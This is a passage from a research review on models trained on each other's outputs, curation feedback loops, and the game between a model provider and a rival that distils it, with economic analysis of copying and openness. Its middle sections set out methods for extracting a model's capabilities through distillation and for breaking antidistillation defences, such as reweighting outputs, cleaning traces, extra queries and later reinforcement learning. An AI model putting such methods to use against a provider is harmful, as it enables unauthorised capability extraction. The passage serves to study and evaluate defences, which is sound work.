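| Similarity on maths | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Similarity on public data | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

With half synthetic data, each model roughly kept its own skill and picked up some of the other's. The science model's loss on maths answers fell from 2.0 to 1.4, which means the typical probability it gave to the correct next token rose from about 14% to 25%. With only synthetic data, the maths model got much worse at maths. The OPT models and the larger Llama models followed the same pattern.

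The models' outputs also became more alike. On the public data, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.59 even when the models never saw each other's outputs (*α* = 0), because both kept training on the same books. On science, similarity fell slightly without the exchange and rose to 0.88 with it, so the exchange explains the homogenisation there. But some of that homogenisation comes from learning, since a maths model that gets better at science questions will answer them more like a science model.

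The experiment probably makes learning from a rival look easier than it is on the web. The models wrote their synthetic text in response to prompts from the private datasets, so each received practice material on the same tasks that Vu and colleagues later tested. Text scraped from the web would rarely match those tasks so closely. The results were also less clear with three 1-billion-parameter Llama models. Over eight generations, the third model's loss on its own reasoning task rose from 2.3 to 2.6 at *α* = 0.5, to 2.8 with no synthetic data, and to 2.5 with only synthetic data. Model collapse would lead one to expect the loss to rise most with only synthetic data.

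### Networks of models

Vu and colleagues assume that every developer draws evenly on all the others. Real links are more lopsided, since a company may distil a rival's model without the rival training on that company's outputs. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, therefore treat models as the nodes of a graph, with an arrow from model *j* to model *i* if *i* trains on *j*'s outputs. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of *i*'s synthetic data that comes from *j*, so the weights into each model add up to 1. A model can also train on its own outputs, which is shown as an arrow to itself.

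In each round, model *i* takes the parameters that maximise

*R*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*S*ⱼ,

where *R*ᵢ is the average log-probability that the model gives to its real data and *S*ⱼ is the same quantity for the latest outputs of model *j*. The number *λ*ᵢ sets the weight of synthetic data relative to real data. At *λ* = 1 the two count equally, which corresponds to *α* = 0.5 in the previous model.

Wei and colleagues do not prove that this process has a fixed point. They assume that it has one and ask whether the models return to it after a small disturbance. The answer depends partly on each model's gain, an upper limit on how much it magnifies a disturbance that arrives through its synthetic data:

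*g*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / (*c*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ)).

Here *c*ᵢ measures how sharply the model's fit to its real data worsens when its parameters move, and a larger *c*ᵢ makes the model more resistant to disturbance. *m*ᵢ measures how strongly changes in the models it learns from affect its own training. *e*ᵢ grows with the distance between those models' outputs and its real data, and the theorem requires *e*ᵢ to be smaller than *c*ᵢ. A larger share of synthetic data always raises the gain.

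Multiplying each weight *w*ᵢⱼ by the gain *g*ᵢ produces a matrix D. If its spectral radius is below 1, small disturbances die out. For two models whose synthetic data come only from each other, the radius is √(*g*₁*g*₂). With gains of 1.5 and 0.5, it is about 0.87, so the pair is stable even though the first model can amplify the disturbances it receives. If the second gain rises to 0.8, the radius is about 1.10 and stability is no longer guaranteed.

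The same holds for longer feedback cycles, in which a model's outputs return to it through several others. A cycle's gain is the geometric mean of the entries of D along it, and the spectral radius is at least the largest cycle gain. A single cycle of any length therefore violates the condition if its gain is 1 or more, whatever the rest of the network looks like. Wei and colleagues suggest supplying extra real data to the models that amplify disturbances most.

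They also say that the strongest cycle is the main influence on the spectral radius, but their own numerical check shows that this can be badly wrong. In a fully connected network of four very simple models, the strongest cycle had a gain of only 0.225, while the spectral radius of D was 0.900 because many weak cycles added up. The condition is also cautious, guaranteeing stability for that network only up to a synthetic share of 56%, when the true limit was 83%. Connecting the models made them more stable. When one unusually sensitive model trained only on its own outputs, a disturbance shrank by just 10% a round. In the full network, where the other models diluted its errors, disturbances shrank by 40% a round.

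### How much difference survives

Models can be perfectly stable and still end up alike. Wei and colleagues measure diversity as the variance, across models, of their average outputs. If each model reproduces its training mixture exactly, its average output at the fixed point is

(its real-data average + *λ* × the weighted average of the outputs it trains on) / (1 + *λ*).

Suppose two models have real data centred at 0 and 10, each draws equally on both models' outputs, and *λ* is 1. The average of their outputs is 5, so after one round the first model settles at (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 and the second at (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5. The variance between their centres falls by three quarters, from 25 to 6.25, and stays there because each model keeps training on its own real data.

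For networks in which influence is equal in both directions and all models have the same *λ*, Wei and colleagues proved that the diversity of the outputs is at most

1/(1 + *λμ*₂)²

times the diversity of the real data. The number *μ*₂, called the algebraic connectivity, is 0 if the network splits into separate groups and larger when there are few bottlenecks between its parts. In the example it is 1, so the formula gives exactly the quarter found above. If each model instead took 90% of its synthetic data from itself, *μ*₂ would be 0.2. The two models would settle at about 0.8 and 9.2, with a variance of 17.4.

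This result does not carry over to one-way copying. Wei and colleagues also give a bound for networks of any shape, but it can never fall below twice the diversity of the real data, so it can't show that diversity shrinks. Diversity can even grow. For example, suppose three models have data centred at 0, 5 and 10, and the middle one trains on the outputs of the first while the other two use only their own. With *λ* = 1, the middle model moves to 2.5 and the variance rises from 16.7 to 18.1. A model that copies one extreme becomes more like its teacher but less like the other models. This matters for distillation, which usually runs in one direction.

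Wei and colleagues tested the theory with four image generators on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. In every network they tried, more synthetic data made the generated images less like real ones. To study diversity, they gave one model pictures from all ten classes and each of the others pictures from only two or three. The connected models grew more alike, and did so faster with more synthetic data or stronger links. Models that trained alone did not grow more alike, but their differences came from instability rather than useful specialisation.

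The evidence about the shape of the network is weaker. Shorter feedback cycles seemed to slow the damage on CIFAR-10, where each setting was run only once, but they sometimes sped it up in tests with simpler artificial data. Wei and colleagues claim that denser networks lost diversity faster, but this is hard to judge because they describe one of their four networks as less dense than two others in the main text and as fully connected in the appendix.

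### When people choose which outputs survive

So far every output has had the same chance of entering the training data, but on the web people post the outputs they like and discard the rest. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) showed that a single model trained on outputs selected this way shifts toward whatever people prefer. If selection doubles the odds of a preferred kind of picture in each round, its share rises from 10% to 99% in ten rounds.

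With two models, selecting training data more carefully can make things worse. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) let each model train on a mixture of real data, unselected outputs and outputs that people selected. The outputs can come from either model. They define a model's alignment as its average reward from its own users. If the share of real data is large enough, the two models settle at a single stable point, and the paper studies how that point moves when one developer adds more selected data.

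A small invented example shows how the effect can reverse. A text model writes captions for an image model, and its users want clear captions. Selecting for clarity raises clarity by 1 unit but also happens to reduce length by 4. Shorter captions lead the image model to make vaguer pictures, and captions for vaguer pictures are less clear. Each unit of lost length lowers clarity by half a unit in this way, so the final change in clarity is 1 − 2 = −1, even though every selection favoured clear captions.

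Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example, but it is a poor illustration. With their numbers, a disturbance grows by a factor of about 1.6 each time the two models retrain, so the models would move away from the supposed stable point.

Their experiments provide more convincing evidence of harm to the other model. In an artificial system they could solve exactly, more selection for the first model always raised that model's alignment. It raised the second model's alignment when the link between the two was weak, but lowered it when the link was strong.

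They also trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, one for users who like warm colours and one for users who like cool colours, and increased the selected share of the warm model's data from 50% to 60%. This raised the warm model's reward in the four settings where at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. It lowered the reward in a fifth setting, where more of the data came from the cool model, and made little difference in a sixth, where the two models depended heavily on each other. The drop makes sense because part of the "selected" data then reflected the tastes of the cool model's users.

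A test with small language models did not reproduce the reversal. One model summarised long articles, the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on the other's outputs. Each model's performance on its own task hardly changed, because what the models learned from short texts did not carry over to long ones, or vice versa.

### When preferences change too

People's tastes may also drift toward what models show them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a single model whose users' preferences move slightly toward its average output after every round. Without real data, any kind of output can displace all others if it starts with a large enough advantage, and the users then come to prefer it. With enough real data, the model and its users approach the same equilibrium from any starting point.

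They illustrated both cases on CIFAR-10. With only synthetic data and users who initially favoured airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially favoured cats, cats became dominant instead. With 90% real data, all ten classes kept roughly equal shares, whether users initially favoured airplanes or cats.

Changing tastes explain little of this takeover, which would have been much the same with fixed preferences. Preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output each round, so after 20 rounds users still kept about 82% of their original taste. The theorem about a single equilibrium also gives almost no support to the experiment with real data. At the selection strength Wei, Xie and colleagues used, the theorem applies only if synthetic data make up less than about one part in ten billion of the mixture, and the experiment used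 10%. They acknowledge that their bounds are worst cases, so the evidence for stability at realistic mixtures comes from the simulations rather than the proof.

The kind of real data a developer adds can matter as much as the amount. Wei, Xie and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output, and assumed that pictures of these classes were expensive to collect. With 50% real data, spread evenly over the ten classes, ships fell to 5.9%. Using 80% real data met the target but cost 60% more. A mixture with only 33% real data, concentrated on the classes that needed protection, also met the target and cost just 7% more than the 50% mixture.

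### Fixed rules instead of choices

In most of these models, developers retrain by fixed rules, so the models leave out how developers might react to each other. In the example with data centred at 0 and 10, if the first developer stopped using synthetic data, its model would return from 2.5 to 0. The second model would drop from 7.5 to about 6.7, further from its own data, although its developer had changed nothing. The second developer might then want to use less synthetic data too, or to filter out the first model's outputs. Predicting that reaction requires specifying the developers' payoffs, such as what customers will pay for a distinctive product, as in work where developers choose how much to differ.

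Two of the studies of human selection come closer to modeling strategic behavior. The developer who chooses real data to protect frogs and ships looks ahead to where the process will end, much like the leader in a Stackelberg game, but the users change according to a fixed formula. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) consider people who select outputs to mislead the model. They found that the average reward of the model's users may then fluctuate instead of rising to its maximum. A competitor could try this by posing as ordinary users, but the developer in their analysis keeps retraining by the same rule and never learns to distrust the selections.

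## The game between a provider and a rival that distils its model

Unlike retraining by a fixed rule, distillation lets both sides adapt to each other. The provider can change what its model reveals, and the rival can change how it uses the outputs it collects. Researchers have modelled this as a game and measured how well several defences work in it.

### The provider's dilemma

When a customer asks a model to prove a theorem, the most useful answer writes out every step, which also makes it the best training data for a student model. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that leaving steps out would hurt an honest researcher as well as a rival. The provider often can't tell which of the two sent the request. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly notes in its brief *Adversarial Distillation*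 (2026) that developers have a strong model grade answers and explain its grading for harmless reasons as well as for distillation.

The dilemma is sharpest for reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that many models write before their final answer. A provider can hide them, shorten them or use antidistillation, which alters a model's outputs so that a student model learns less from them. Each option also takes something away from customers.

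### Value and budgets

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) model this trade-off as a Stackelberg game with the provider as leader. The provider starts with its undefended model, the reference teacher. It then releases a modified version, the released teacher, which gives the same kinds of output with altered probabilities. The rival collects the released teacher's outputs and chooses how much weight to give each one when training its student. These weights define the student's effective training distribution. A passive rival weights all outputs equally, while an adaptive rival gives more weight to the outputs the student learns most from.

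Every output *y* has a value *v*(*y*), which measures how much training on it would improve the student at some task. The rival wants the average value of its training data to be high and the provider wants it to be low.

Both sides face limits. If the released teacher strays too far from the reference teacher, customers get bad answers. The rival, for its part, can only emphasise outputs it has received. Allouah and colleagues express both limits with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution *p* is from another, *q*:

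D(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)).

The sum runs over all outputs, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and infinite if *p* includes an output that *q* never produces. This fits the rival's situation, because it can't train on an answer that the released teacher never gives. The provider's budget *ε* limits how far the released teacher can diverge from the reference teacher, and the rival's budget *ρ* limits how far its training distribution can diverge from the released teacher. Both budgets apply to the divergence averaged over prompts. The provider looks for the released teacher that minimises the highest average value the rival can reach.

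### How each side responds

For a given released teacher, the rival's best response is

training(*y*) ∝ released(*y*) × exp(*ηv*(*y*)),

where ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The provider's best response to a passive rival has the opposite sign:

released(*y*) ∝ reference(*y*) × exp(−*λv*(*y*)).

The numbers *η* and *λ* depend on the budgets, and a larger budget allows a larger number.

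The exponential form follows from how KL divergence grows as the rival changes the distribution. When the rival moves a small amount of probability from output B to output A, it gains *v*(A) − *v*(B) per unit moved and uses up its divergence budget at a rate of log(ratio at A) − log(ratio at B), where the ratio is an output's new probability divided by its old one. At the best distribution, every such move must offer the same gain per unit of budget, or the rival could improve by making more of the better moves. The logarithm of the ratio therefore rises linearly with value, so the ratio rises exponentially. Allouah and colleagues prove the result differently. They score each distribution by its average value minus 1/*η* times its divergence from the released teacher, and show that any alternative scores lower than the exponential one by 1/*η* times the divergence between the two.

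In a small example of both responses, a teacher gives a full solution or a vague one with equal probability. A full solution has value 1 and a vague one has value 0. If the provider halves the weight of full solutions, their probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3. An adaptive rival then multiplies that weight by 4. The table gives the average value of the training data.

| | Passive rival | Adaptive rival |
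|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| **Defence** | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The defence helps in both columns, but an adaptive rival facing it still does better than a passive rival facing no defence. The table slightly understates the benefit to the provider, because it fixes the factor of 4, whereas the game fixes the rival's budget. Going from 1/2 to 0.80 requires a budget of 0.19, and going from 1/3 to 0.67 requires 0.23. With a budget of 0.19, the rival would reach only 0.64 against the defence.

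A provider that expects an adaptive rival should also defend differently. Allouah and colleagues prove that the full game has an optimal pair of choices, and their result implies that, for a single prompt, the provider should penalise outputs according to exp(*ηv*) instead of *v*. If exp(*η*) = 4, outputs with values 0, 1 and 2 count as 1, 4 and 16. The provider should therefore penalise the most valuable outputs much more heavily and allow more of the middling ones. Nobody has tested this defence. The two defences in Allouah and colleagues' experiments follow the simpler rule for a passive rival.

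### Two defences

To use the rule, a provider has to estimate *v* without knowing what model the rival will train, so it uses a proxy student, a small model that stands in for the rival's. It also has to apply the rule one token at a time, because it can't list every possible answer in advance.

Antidistillation sampling predates the game. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, wanted the teacher to favour tokens that would make a student worse at a task if it trained on them. Simulating a training step for every possible token would take far too long, so they found a shortcut. The provider works out once which small change to the proxy's weights would most damage its performance, and keeps a copy of the proxy with that change. While the teacher writes, each candidate token gets the score

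(log-probability under the damaged copy − log-probability under the proxy) / size of the change.

A token to which the damaged copy assigns a higher probability would push a student toward the damage. The provider multiplies the score by *λ* and adds it to the teacher's own log-probability. In one of Savani and colleagues' tests, the teacher could keep 70% accuracy while students ended up worse than before distillation. When the researchers instead made the teacher's outputs more random, its accuracy had to fall to 20% to have the same effect on students.

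Allouah and colleagues show that this method approximates the provider's best response if *v* is the improvement from one small training step. They also propose a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts, which takes an output to be valuable if the teacher finds it much more likely than the proxy does. With that choice of *v*, the best response becomes a blend of the two models:

log released(*y*) = (1 − *γ*) log reference(*y*) + *γ* log proxy(*y*) + constant.

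If the teacher gives a token a probability of 80%, the proxy gives it 20%, and there is only one alternative, the blend at *γ* = 0.65 gives the token about 40%. When the two models agree on a token's probability, the blend leaves it unchanged.

### What happened when the rival adapted

Allouah and colleagues' experiment used a 7-billion-parameter teacher, which DeepSeek had itself made by distillation, and a Qwen proxy and a Llama student with about 3 billion parameters each. The tasks were school maths word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH). The adaptive rival only reweighted outputs it already had, so the results are a lower bound on what a more resourceful rival could achieve. The table gives averages over three runs, with generation time relative to the undefended teacher.

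| | Teacher's accuracy | Student, passive rival | Student, adaptive rival | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K, no defence** | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.00 |
| **GSM8K, antidistillation sampling** | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.93 |
| **GSM8K, Product-of-Experts** | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.64 |
| **MATH, no defence** | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.00 |
| **MATH, antidistillation sampling** | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.85 |
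| **MATH, Product-of-Experts** | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.33 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers the accuracy of the provider's model by 5 points. It lowers the student's accuracy by 23 points when the rival is passive but by only 5 when the rival adapts, so against an adaptive rival the defence hurts the provider's customers about as much as the competitor. Product-of-Experts lowers the teacher's accuracy by about 6 points and that of the adaptive rival's student by about 7. The gap between 52% and 49% is too small, given the variation between runs, to show which defence is stronger. The MATH results show the same pattern but are noisier.

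Adapting made no difference when there was no defence, although the two-output example suggests it should have helped a lot. The undefended traces were probably all about equally useful. If so, the defences created the differences in value that the adaptive rival exploited. Some of these differences are easy to see, since antidistillation sampling made the teacher repeat a word like "raid" over and over in parts of some traces. But garbled text explains only part of the adaptive rival's advantage. In a separate run, Allouah and colleagues discarded the visibly garbled traces and trained a passive student on the rest. That student gained 3 points with antidistillation sampling and 5 with Product-of-Experts, but still finished 16 and 13 points behind the adaptive rival's student.

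Customers also have to read these traces. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate from 1 to 5 how easily a person could check the reasoning. Product-of-Experts traces scored much closer to the undefended teacher's than antidistillation sampling traces did. Human ratings of 30 traces agreed fairly well with Claude's. The clearest advantages of Product-of-Experts are its speed and how easily people can check its traces.

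### What counts as breaking a defence

In the game, *ρ* limits how selectively the rival can use the outputs it has, but says nothing about how many it can request. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a claim about a defence means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. Theirs has three parts:

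- the query budget, which is the number of requests the attacker can make;
- the data budget, which is the number of different prompts it has;
- the interface profile, which covers what users can send to the model and what they get back.

Anything the attacker does with the text afterwards counts as free, because the provider can't prevent it.

Libon and colleagues applied this to antidistillation sampling, using the same models and prompts as Savani and colleagues. In the original test, the rival made one request per prompt and did not clean up the collected text. Simple clean-up raised the student above its undistilled accuracy at every defence strength that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. With twice as many requests as prompts, the student was almost as accurate as one trained on undefended outputs at the three mildest of the five strengths tested. With a large query budget, a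 change to one feature of the interface, which some commercial providers offer and others have withdrawn, let the student recover almost completely at all five strengths.

They also give a good reason to assume that the attacker can make extra requests. A defence that makes the teacher less accurate forces ordinary customers to ask again when an answer is wrong. If the provider allows enough requests to make up for this, a rival posing as a customer gets the same allowance. The loss of accuracy therefore helps determine how large an attack the defence has to withstand.

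The rival's training after distillation also affects how well a defence works. Javaheri and colleagues trained small students on a teacher protected by antidistillation sampling, then trained them further with reinforcement learning on maths problems. They tested the defence at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. Right after distillation, the students of the defended teachers were worse than the student of an undefended one. After reinforcement learning, the gap almost disappeared for the two milder strengths, and those students did better than one that had skipped distillation. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student but also left the teacher with little practical use.

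This result complicates the game as well as the defence. An example that barely improves a student immediately may still show it a method that reinforcement learning can later make reliable. The example's value then depends on the rest of the rival's training, which the provider can't see.

### Weaker defences and hidden reasoning

Many other defences fail even against a passive rival. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine versions of three simple ideas: paraphrasing the teacher's answers, replacing some with deliberately wrong ones, and withholding information. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 7 billion. For each defence, Jiang compared the loss to the student with the loss to the teacher's own users.

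Paraphrasing did not lower the student's score on a maths test, which was 69.4% after the heaviest paraphrasing and 67.8% with no defence. Replacing 30% of the answers with wrong ones only reduced the student's score to 66.6%, but it cut the teacher's own maths score by nearly a quarter. Only removing the reasoning made a large difference, reducing the student's score to 31.4%. This didn't work for programming, where the student's score rose slightly from 91.5% to 93.9%. Jiang suggests that a program already contains the logic of its own solution, so the student can learn from it without an explanation.

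Stripping the reasoning also cut the teacher's own maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%, which Jiang presents as a drawback of the defence. The drop is puzzling because the teacher writes a full solution before the defence removes everything except the final answer, and deleting the working shouldn't make a correct answer wrong. Perhaps the removal step often lost the answer too. If it did, the student trained on many bad answers, and the missing reasoning explains less of the student's decline than it seems to.

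A defence can also look good because nobody checked how it changed the text. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Ma, Yeoh and colleagues rewrote the teacher's finished traces. According to Allouah and colleagues, the paper reported that this cut a student's GSM8K accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6% while the teacher's rose slightly. But when Allouah and colleagues examined the published training data, they found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2, too few for a customer to follow the reasoning.

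Commercial providers mostly let the model reason in private and show users a summary, which protects accuracy but makes answers harder to check. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a company document, describes Anthropic's approach. The company has summarised its models' reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4. For Claude Fable 5, it also shortens much of the text the model writes between tool calls. To test these defences, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts. The defences clearly reduced those models' gains in programming and cybersecurity, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

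A student can still learn a lot from summaries of a model's reasoning. Allouah and colleagues trained their Llama student on the reasoning text that three commercial models returned with their answers. Its GSM8K accuracy reached 52% to 55%, versus 3% when trained on questions and answers alone. On MATH, the reasoning text raised accuracy only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Javaheri and colleagues found that summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini were about as useful to a small student as the full hidden reasoning if reinforcement learning followed distillation. They note that Anthropic's test stopped after distillation, so it may have overstated how much protection summarising gives.

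### Detecting copying afterwards

A provider that can't prevent copying may still be able to prove it. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing watermark. Before each new token, a secret key and the last two tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is "green", and the teacher slightly favours green tokens. The choice looks random to a reader, but a student trained on enough of this text learns some of the preference.

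To test a suspect model, the provider takes *n* contexts and calculates the average probability *g* that the model gives to green tokens. A model that never learned from marked text should average about 0.5. The chance that it would score *g* or higher by luck is at most

exp(−2*n*(*g* − 0.5)²).

When *g* = 0.51, this limit is 14% with 10,000 contexts, which is too high to prove much, and 0.03% with 40,000 contexts.

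The older watermark favours all green tokens equally. Xu and colleagues instead put most of the extra weight on green tokens to which a proxy student already assigns high probability, because a student learns those most easily. In a GSM8K example where the teacher was equally accurate under both watermarks, this lowered the limit on the probability of a false accusation from 0.09 to 0.01. A provider that screened 100 innocent models at that level could still expect up to one false accusation, so it would want stronger evidence before going to court.

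Fingerprints also weaken when only part of the student's training data is marked. Xu and colleagues expect this to be typical, since providers would rather mark suspicious traffic than degrade everyone's answers. They tested partial marking with a mark so strong that it cut the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K to 52%. Allouah and colleagues measured 87% for the same teacher without a defence.

Detection affects a rival's decision to copy only if it has consequences for the rival. In a single-round game, a rival that already has its training data loses nothing when the provider finds out. A fingerprint deters copying if the provider can later close accounts or sue, and if the rival expects to lose more from this than it gains by copying.

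### Where the game is too simple

The game has only one teacher, but real rivals can switch to another, as Zhipu's move away from Claude Fable showed. If two providers sell models of similar quality, a defence by one may inconvenience its own customers while the rival learns the same things from the other provider's model.

The game also assumes that the provider releases the same teacher model to everyone. A provider that could recognise its rivals would give them worse answers, and the dilemma would disappear. Anthropic tried something like this with Claude Fable 5, secretly degrading answers when its systems suspected distillation. Researchers objected that hidden changes could corrupt legitimate work, and in June 2026 Anthropic apologised and said it would visibly hand such requests to an older model. Javaheri and colleagues think the most promising defences will be based on patterns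 across many related requests, but rivals spread their requests over many accounts to avoid detection.

The provider's guess about the student can also be wrong. When Allouah and colleagues replaced their 3-billion-parameter proxy with one half that size and left the strength of antidistillation sampling unchanged, the teacher's accuracy dropped from 82% to 21%. Lowering the strength repaired this, and the adaptive rival's student again reached 52%. Product-of-Experts was less sensitive to the change, and the teacher scored 78% without any adjustment.

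The payoffs are also crude. The value of each example doesn't depend on the others, so the thousandth demonstration of a trick is worth as much as the first. KL divergence is a rough proxy for what customers care about, because a teacher that rewords its answers can be as far from the reference teacher as one that gets them wrong.

Mathematics is a convenient test because a computer can check the answers, but it may not be representative of other tasks. Jiang's programming results suggest that hiding the reasoning protects some skills much less than others. But Ma and colleagues reduced a student to near-random guessing on a general knowledge test, so antidistillation can work outside mathematics, at least against a passive rival.

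Finally, the game ends after the provider commits once and the rival responds once. In practice, rivals keep adjusting, as MiniMax did when Anthropic released a new model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Stackelberg game that also considers whether the rival can detect the defence. The provider in this game changes only a few influential parts of each trace, so that the rest stays coherent. Hiding the defence would matter more over several rounds, because a rival that notices it in one round can change its methods, or its teacher, in the next.

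## Developers' choices about copying, release and differentiation

In the distillation game, each side's payoff depends on how much a student model learns. Companies care about profit, which also depends on how much business a copy takes away, how much of a model its owner releases, and how much products differ. Most models of these choices come from economics, and many of their conclusions depend on assumed payoffs.

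### A promise not to copy

In an invented two-step game, a leader first publishes either rich outputs, which include the full reasoning, or summaries. A follower sees which the leader chose, then either copies the outputs or trains its model alone. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower trains alone | Follower copies |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader publishes rich outputs** | 6, 3 | 3, 5 |
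| **Leader publishes summaries** | 4, 2 | 4, 1 |

If the leader publishes rich outputs, the follower copies them, because it gets 5 by copying and 3 by training alone. If the leader publishes summaries, the follower trains alone, because it gets 2 that way and 1 by copying. The leader therefore expects 3 from rich outputs and 4 from summaries, so it publishes summaries. The leader ends up with 4 and the follower with 2, though they would get 6 and 3 if the leader published rich outputs and the follower trained alone. The follower could promise not to copy, but the promise is not credible, because the follower would gain 2 by breaking it once the rich outputs were available.

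An expected penalty of more than 2 would deter the follower from copying. Repeating the game might also deter it, if the leader plays a form of grim trigger and switches permanently to summaries after it detects copying. With these payoffs, the follower would keep its promise not to copy if the probability that the game continues after each round is at least 2/3.

The leader could also sell permission to copy. At a price of 2, the payoffs become 5 and 3, which both companies prefer to 4 and 2. The leader might take the money and publish summaries anyway, but the follower would notice immediately, whereas a leader may never find out that a follower has broken a promise not to copy.

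All of this depends on how much copying hurts the leader. If copying reduced the leader's payoff from 6 to 5 instead of to 3, the leader would publish rich outputs despite the copying.

### Copying and the incentive to invest

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, use two ideas from innovation economics that help explain how much a developer loses when its model is copied. Appropriability is a company's ability to control the knowledge its innovations generate. Complementary assets are the specialised infrastructure and skills that a competitor needs in addition to that knowledge. A copy does less damage if the copier lacks the chips to improve it or serve it to many customers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make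 up for such a gap.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes another limit. A student model learns from the situations its teacher encounters, but its own mistakes lead it into situations for which it has no examples. This matters most for agents that do long tasks.

Few economic models treat distillation as a choice and trace its effect on investment. Martens (2025), in *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe*, describes a policy dilemma in which tolerating free-riding promotes competition, while restricting it protects the profits that pay for new models. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* warns, without modelling the effect, that distillation could weaken the incentive to invest. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how more actors seek a capability as the cost of reproducing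 it falls, but the framework is about keeping dangerous capabilities from untrustworthy actors, not about developers' returns.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) has the best data on those returns. It tracks the model versions sold from 2024 to 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch models. Among frontier versions (those in the top tenth by capability when they appeared), the median version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. But the median version still on sale after a year earned about as much in dollars as before, because the market had grown roughly twelvefold.

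In Zhang and colleagues' model, a version's share decays at a rate equal to customers' sensitivity to capability times the growth rate of rivals' capability. Their estimates give a decay rate of 2.78 a year, close to the measured 2.56. As a rough guess, if distillation made rivals' capability grow 10% faster, the predicted time for a version to lose half its share would fall from about 13 weeks to 12. The 10% is hypothetical because the study doesn't distinguish rivals that distilled from those that didn't.

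Zhang and colleagues also ask whether companies invest too much or too little in improving their models. A better model takes customers from rivals. That part of the developer's gain is only a transfer, so it encourages too much investment. But a better model also brings benefits that its developer can't charge for, which leads to too little investment. They estimate the transfer at 74% of the uncharged benefit, so an improvement is worth 17% more to society than to its developer. Distillation could widen that gap by reducing what the developer earns, although cheap copies also benefit users. The estimate assumes a particular model of demand and pricing, and holds rivals' strategies fixed. Customers with long contracts probably switch more slowly than those on OpenRouter.

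### How much to release

Some developers publish weights, documentation and tools, which are much of what a distiller would want. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an incumbent that sets a fee and a level of openness for its foundation model. A customer adapts the model for an application, and a rival later offers an alternative.

Openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, but the customer can reuse some of the published material with the rival's model. The customer's own experience, by contrast, only makes it cheaper to stay. If both models later cost the same, the customer stays when

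*k* × first-period use ≥ first-period openness,

where *k* measures how much the customer learns from use. The table applies their formulas to one of the paper's own examples, in which the fee is 2.5 or 0.5 and openness can't exceed 1.5.

| Learning, *k* | Initial fee | Initial openness | Model the customer uses later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.5 | 1.50 | Rival's |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | Incumbent's |
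| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | Incumbent's |

When learning is weak, keeping the customer costs more than it is worth, so the incumbent opens its model fully, charges the high fee and lets the customer leave. With somewhat stronger learning, it restricts openness to keep the customer. When learning is stronger still, it charges a low fee, which encourages so much use that the customer stays even though the model is almost fully open.

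A law requiring full openness could therefore backfire. At *k* = 0.25, the incumbent could no longer keep the customer, so it would raise its fee. The customer's initial effort to adapt the model would drop from 5.1 to 3.1, while its later effort, now with the rival's model, would rise from 12.9 to 14.1. Xu and colleagues call it an "openness trap" when the early loss of welfare exceeds the later gain. The trap can disappear if customers can take their experience to another model. The analysis is theoretical and holds the underlying models' quality fixed, so it can't show whether openness discourages investment in better ones.

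*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) shows that openness can also discourage the companies that adapt a model. In this game, a specialist keeps more of the revenue from a more open model but pays more of the running costs. It improves the model by

*ω*(1 − *δ*(1 − *ω*) − *cω*)/2,

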